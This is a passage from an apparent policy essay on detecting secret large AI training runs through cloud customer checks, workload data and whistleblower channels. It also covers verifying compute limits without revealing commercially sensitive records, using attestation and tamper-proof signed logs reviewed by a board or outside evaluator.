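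One proposal for finding undeclared runs is to identify who has enough computing power to train a large model. Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also map large clusters using public reports, chip sales or satellite images. A former US executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that threshold equals 100,000 chips, the same number as in the 29-day run.

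Such a map would do little to help find a secret project at a leading AI company, since everyone already knows that the company has the chips. Erben and colleagues also define the task as making sure that nobody has put a model on the EU market without notifying the regulator, and a model that a few executives kept for themselves would never reach that market. A regulator would also have to know that the model existed before using another method Erben and colleagues discuss, which is to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores.

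Workload data from cloud providers and protection for whistleblowers are more promising for this purpose. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so getting the cloud data would require foreign cooperation or voluntary disclosure. Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and the AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations. Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels for anonymous reports from employees of AI developers and cloud providers. Such reports may be the best available check on senior leaders who control all the company's records, although they depend on someone who knows about the run being willing to report it.

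### Checking without revealing the work

Companies have good reasons to limit who sees cluster records, which can reveal how many chips a project uses, roughly how large its model is and when it might finish. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access could also leak the records or have their account stolen. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem between states, where the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure.

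One answer is to collect only readings that contain none of the work itself. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works this way, which they argue removes a central objection to monitoring on shared clouds. But such readings can be commercially sensitive. A competitor with a month of power and utilisation data from every chip would know when a company was training and on what scale.

Another option is to keep the readings private and release only the conclusion. Aarne proposes using attestation to prove claims about a model's general architecture without revealing its weights or all of its code. Harack and colleagues' scheme for states combines special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to analyse confidential information.

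A company could try a simpler version with its board or an outside evaluator. The scheduler, switches and storage system would send signed records to a machine that the executives couldn't alter, running code that both sides had checked. The machine would report only whether any lineage had exceeded the computing registered for it. The evaluator wouldn't need to know the size or purpose of the approved projects, and the company would have little reason to redact the result. Nobody appears to have built this for an AI company, and a report that none had exceeded the limit would be worthless if the executives could leave chips out of the records or add secret projects to the register.

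After an alarm, the evaluator would still have to inspect the job. To tell a hidden run from an experiment that had gone over budget, they might need the job's code, its checkpoints and the name of the person who approved it. The company could agree in advance to give access to those records for only the flagged job, and to send any dispute to a board committee instead of the executives.
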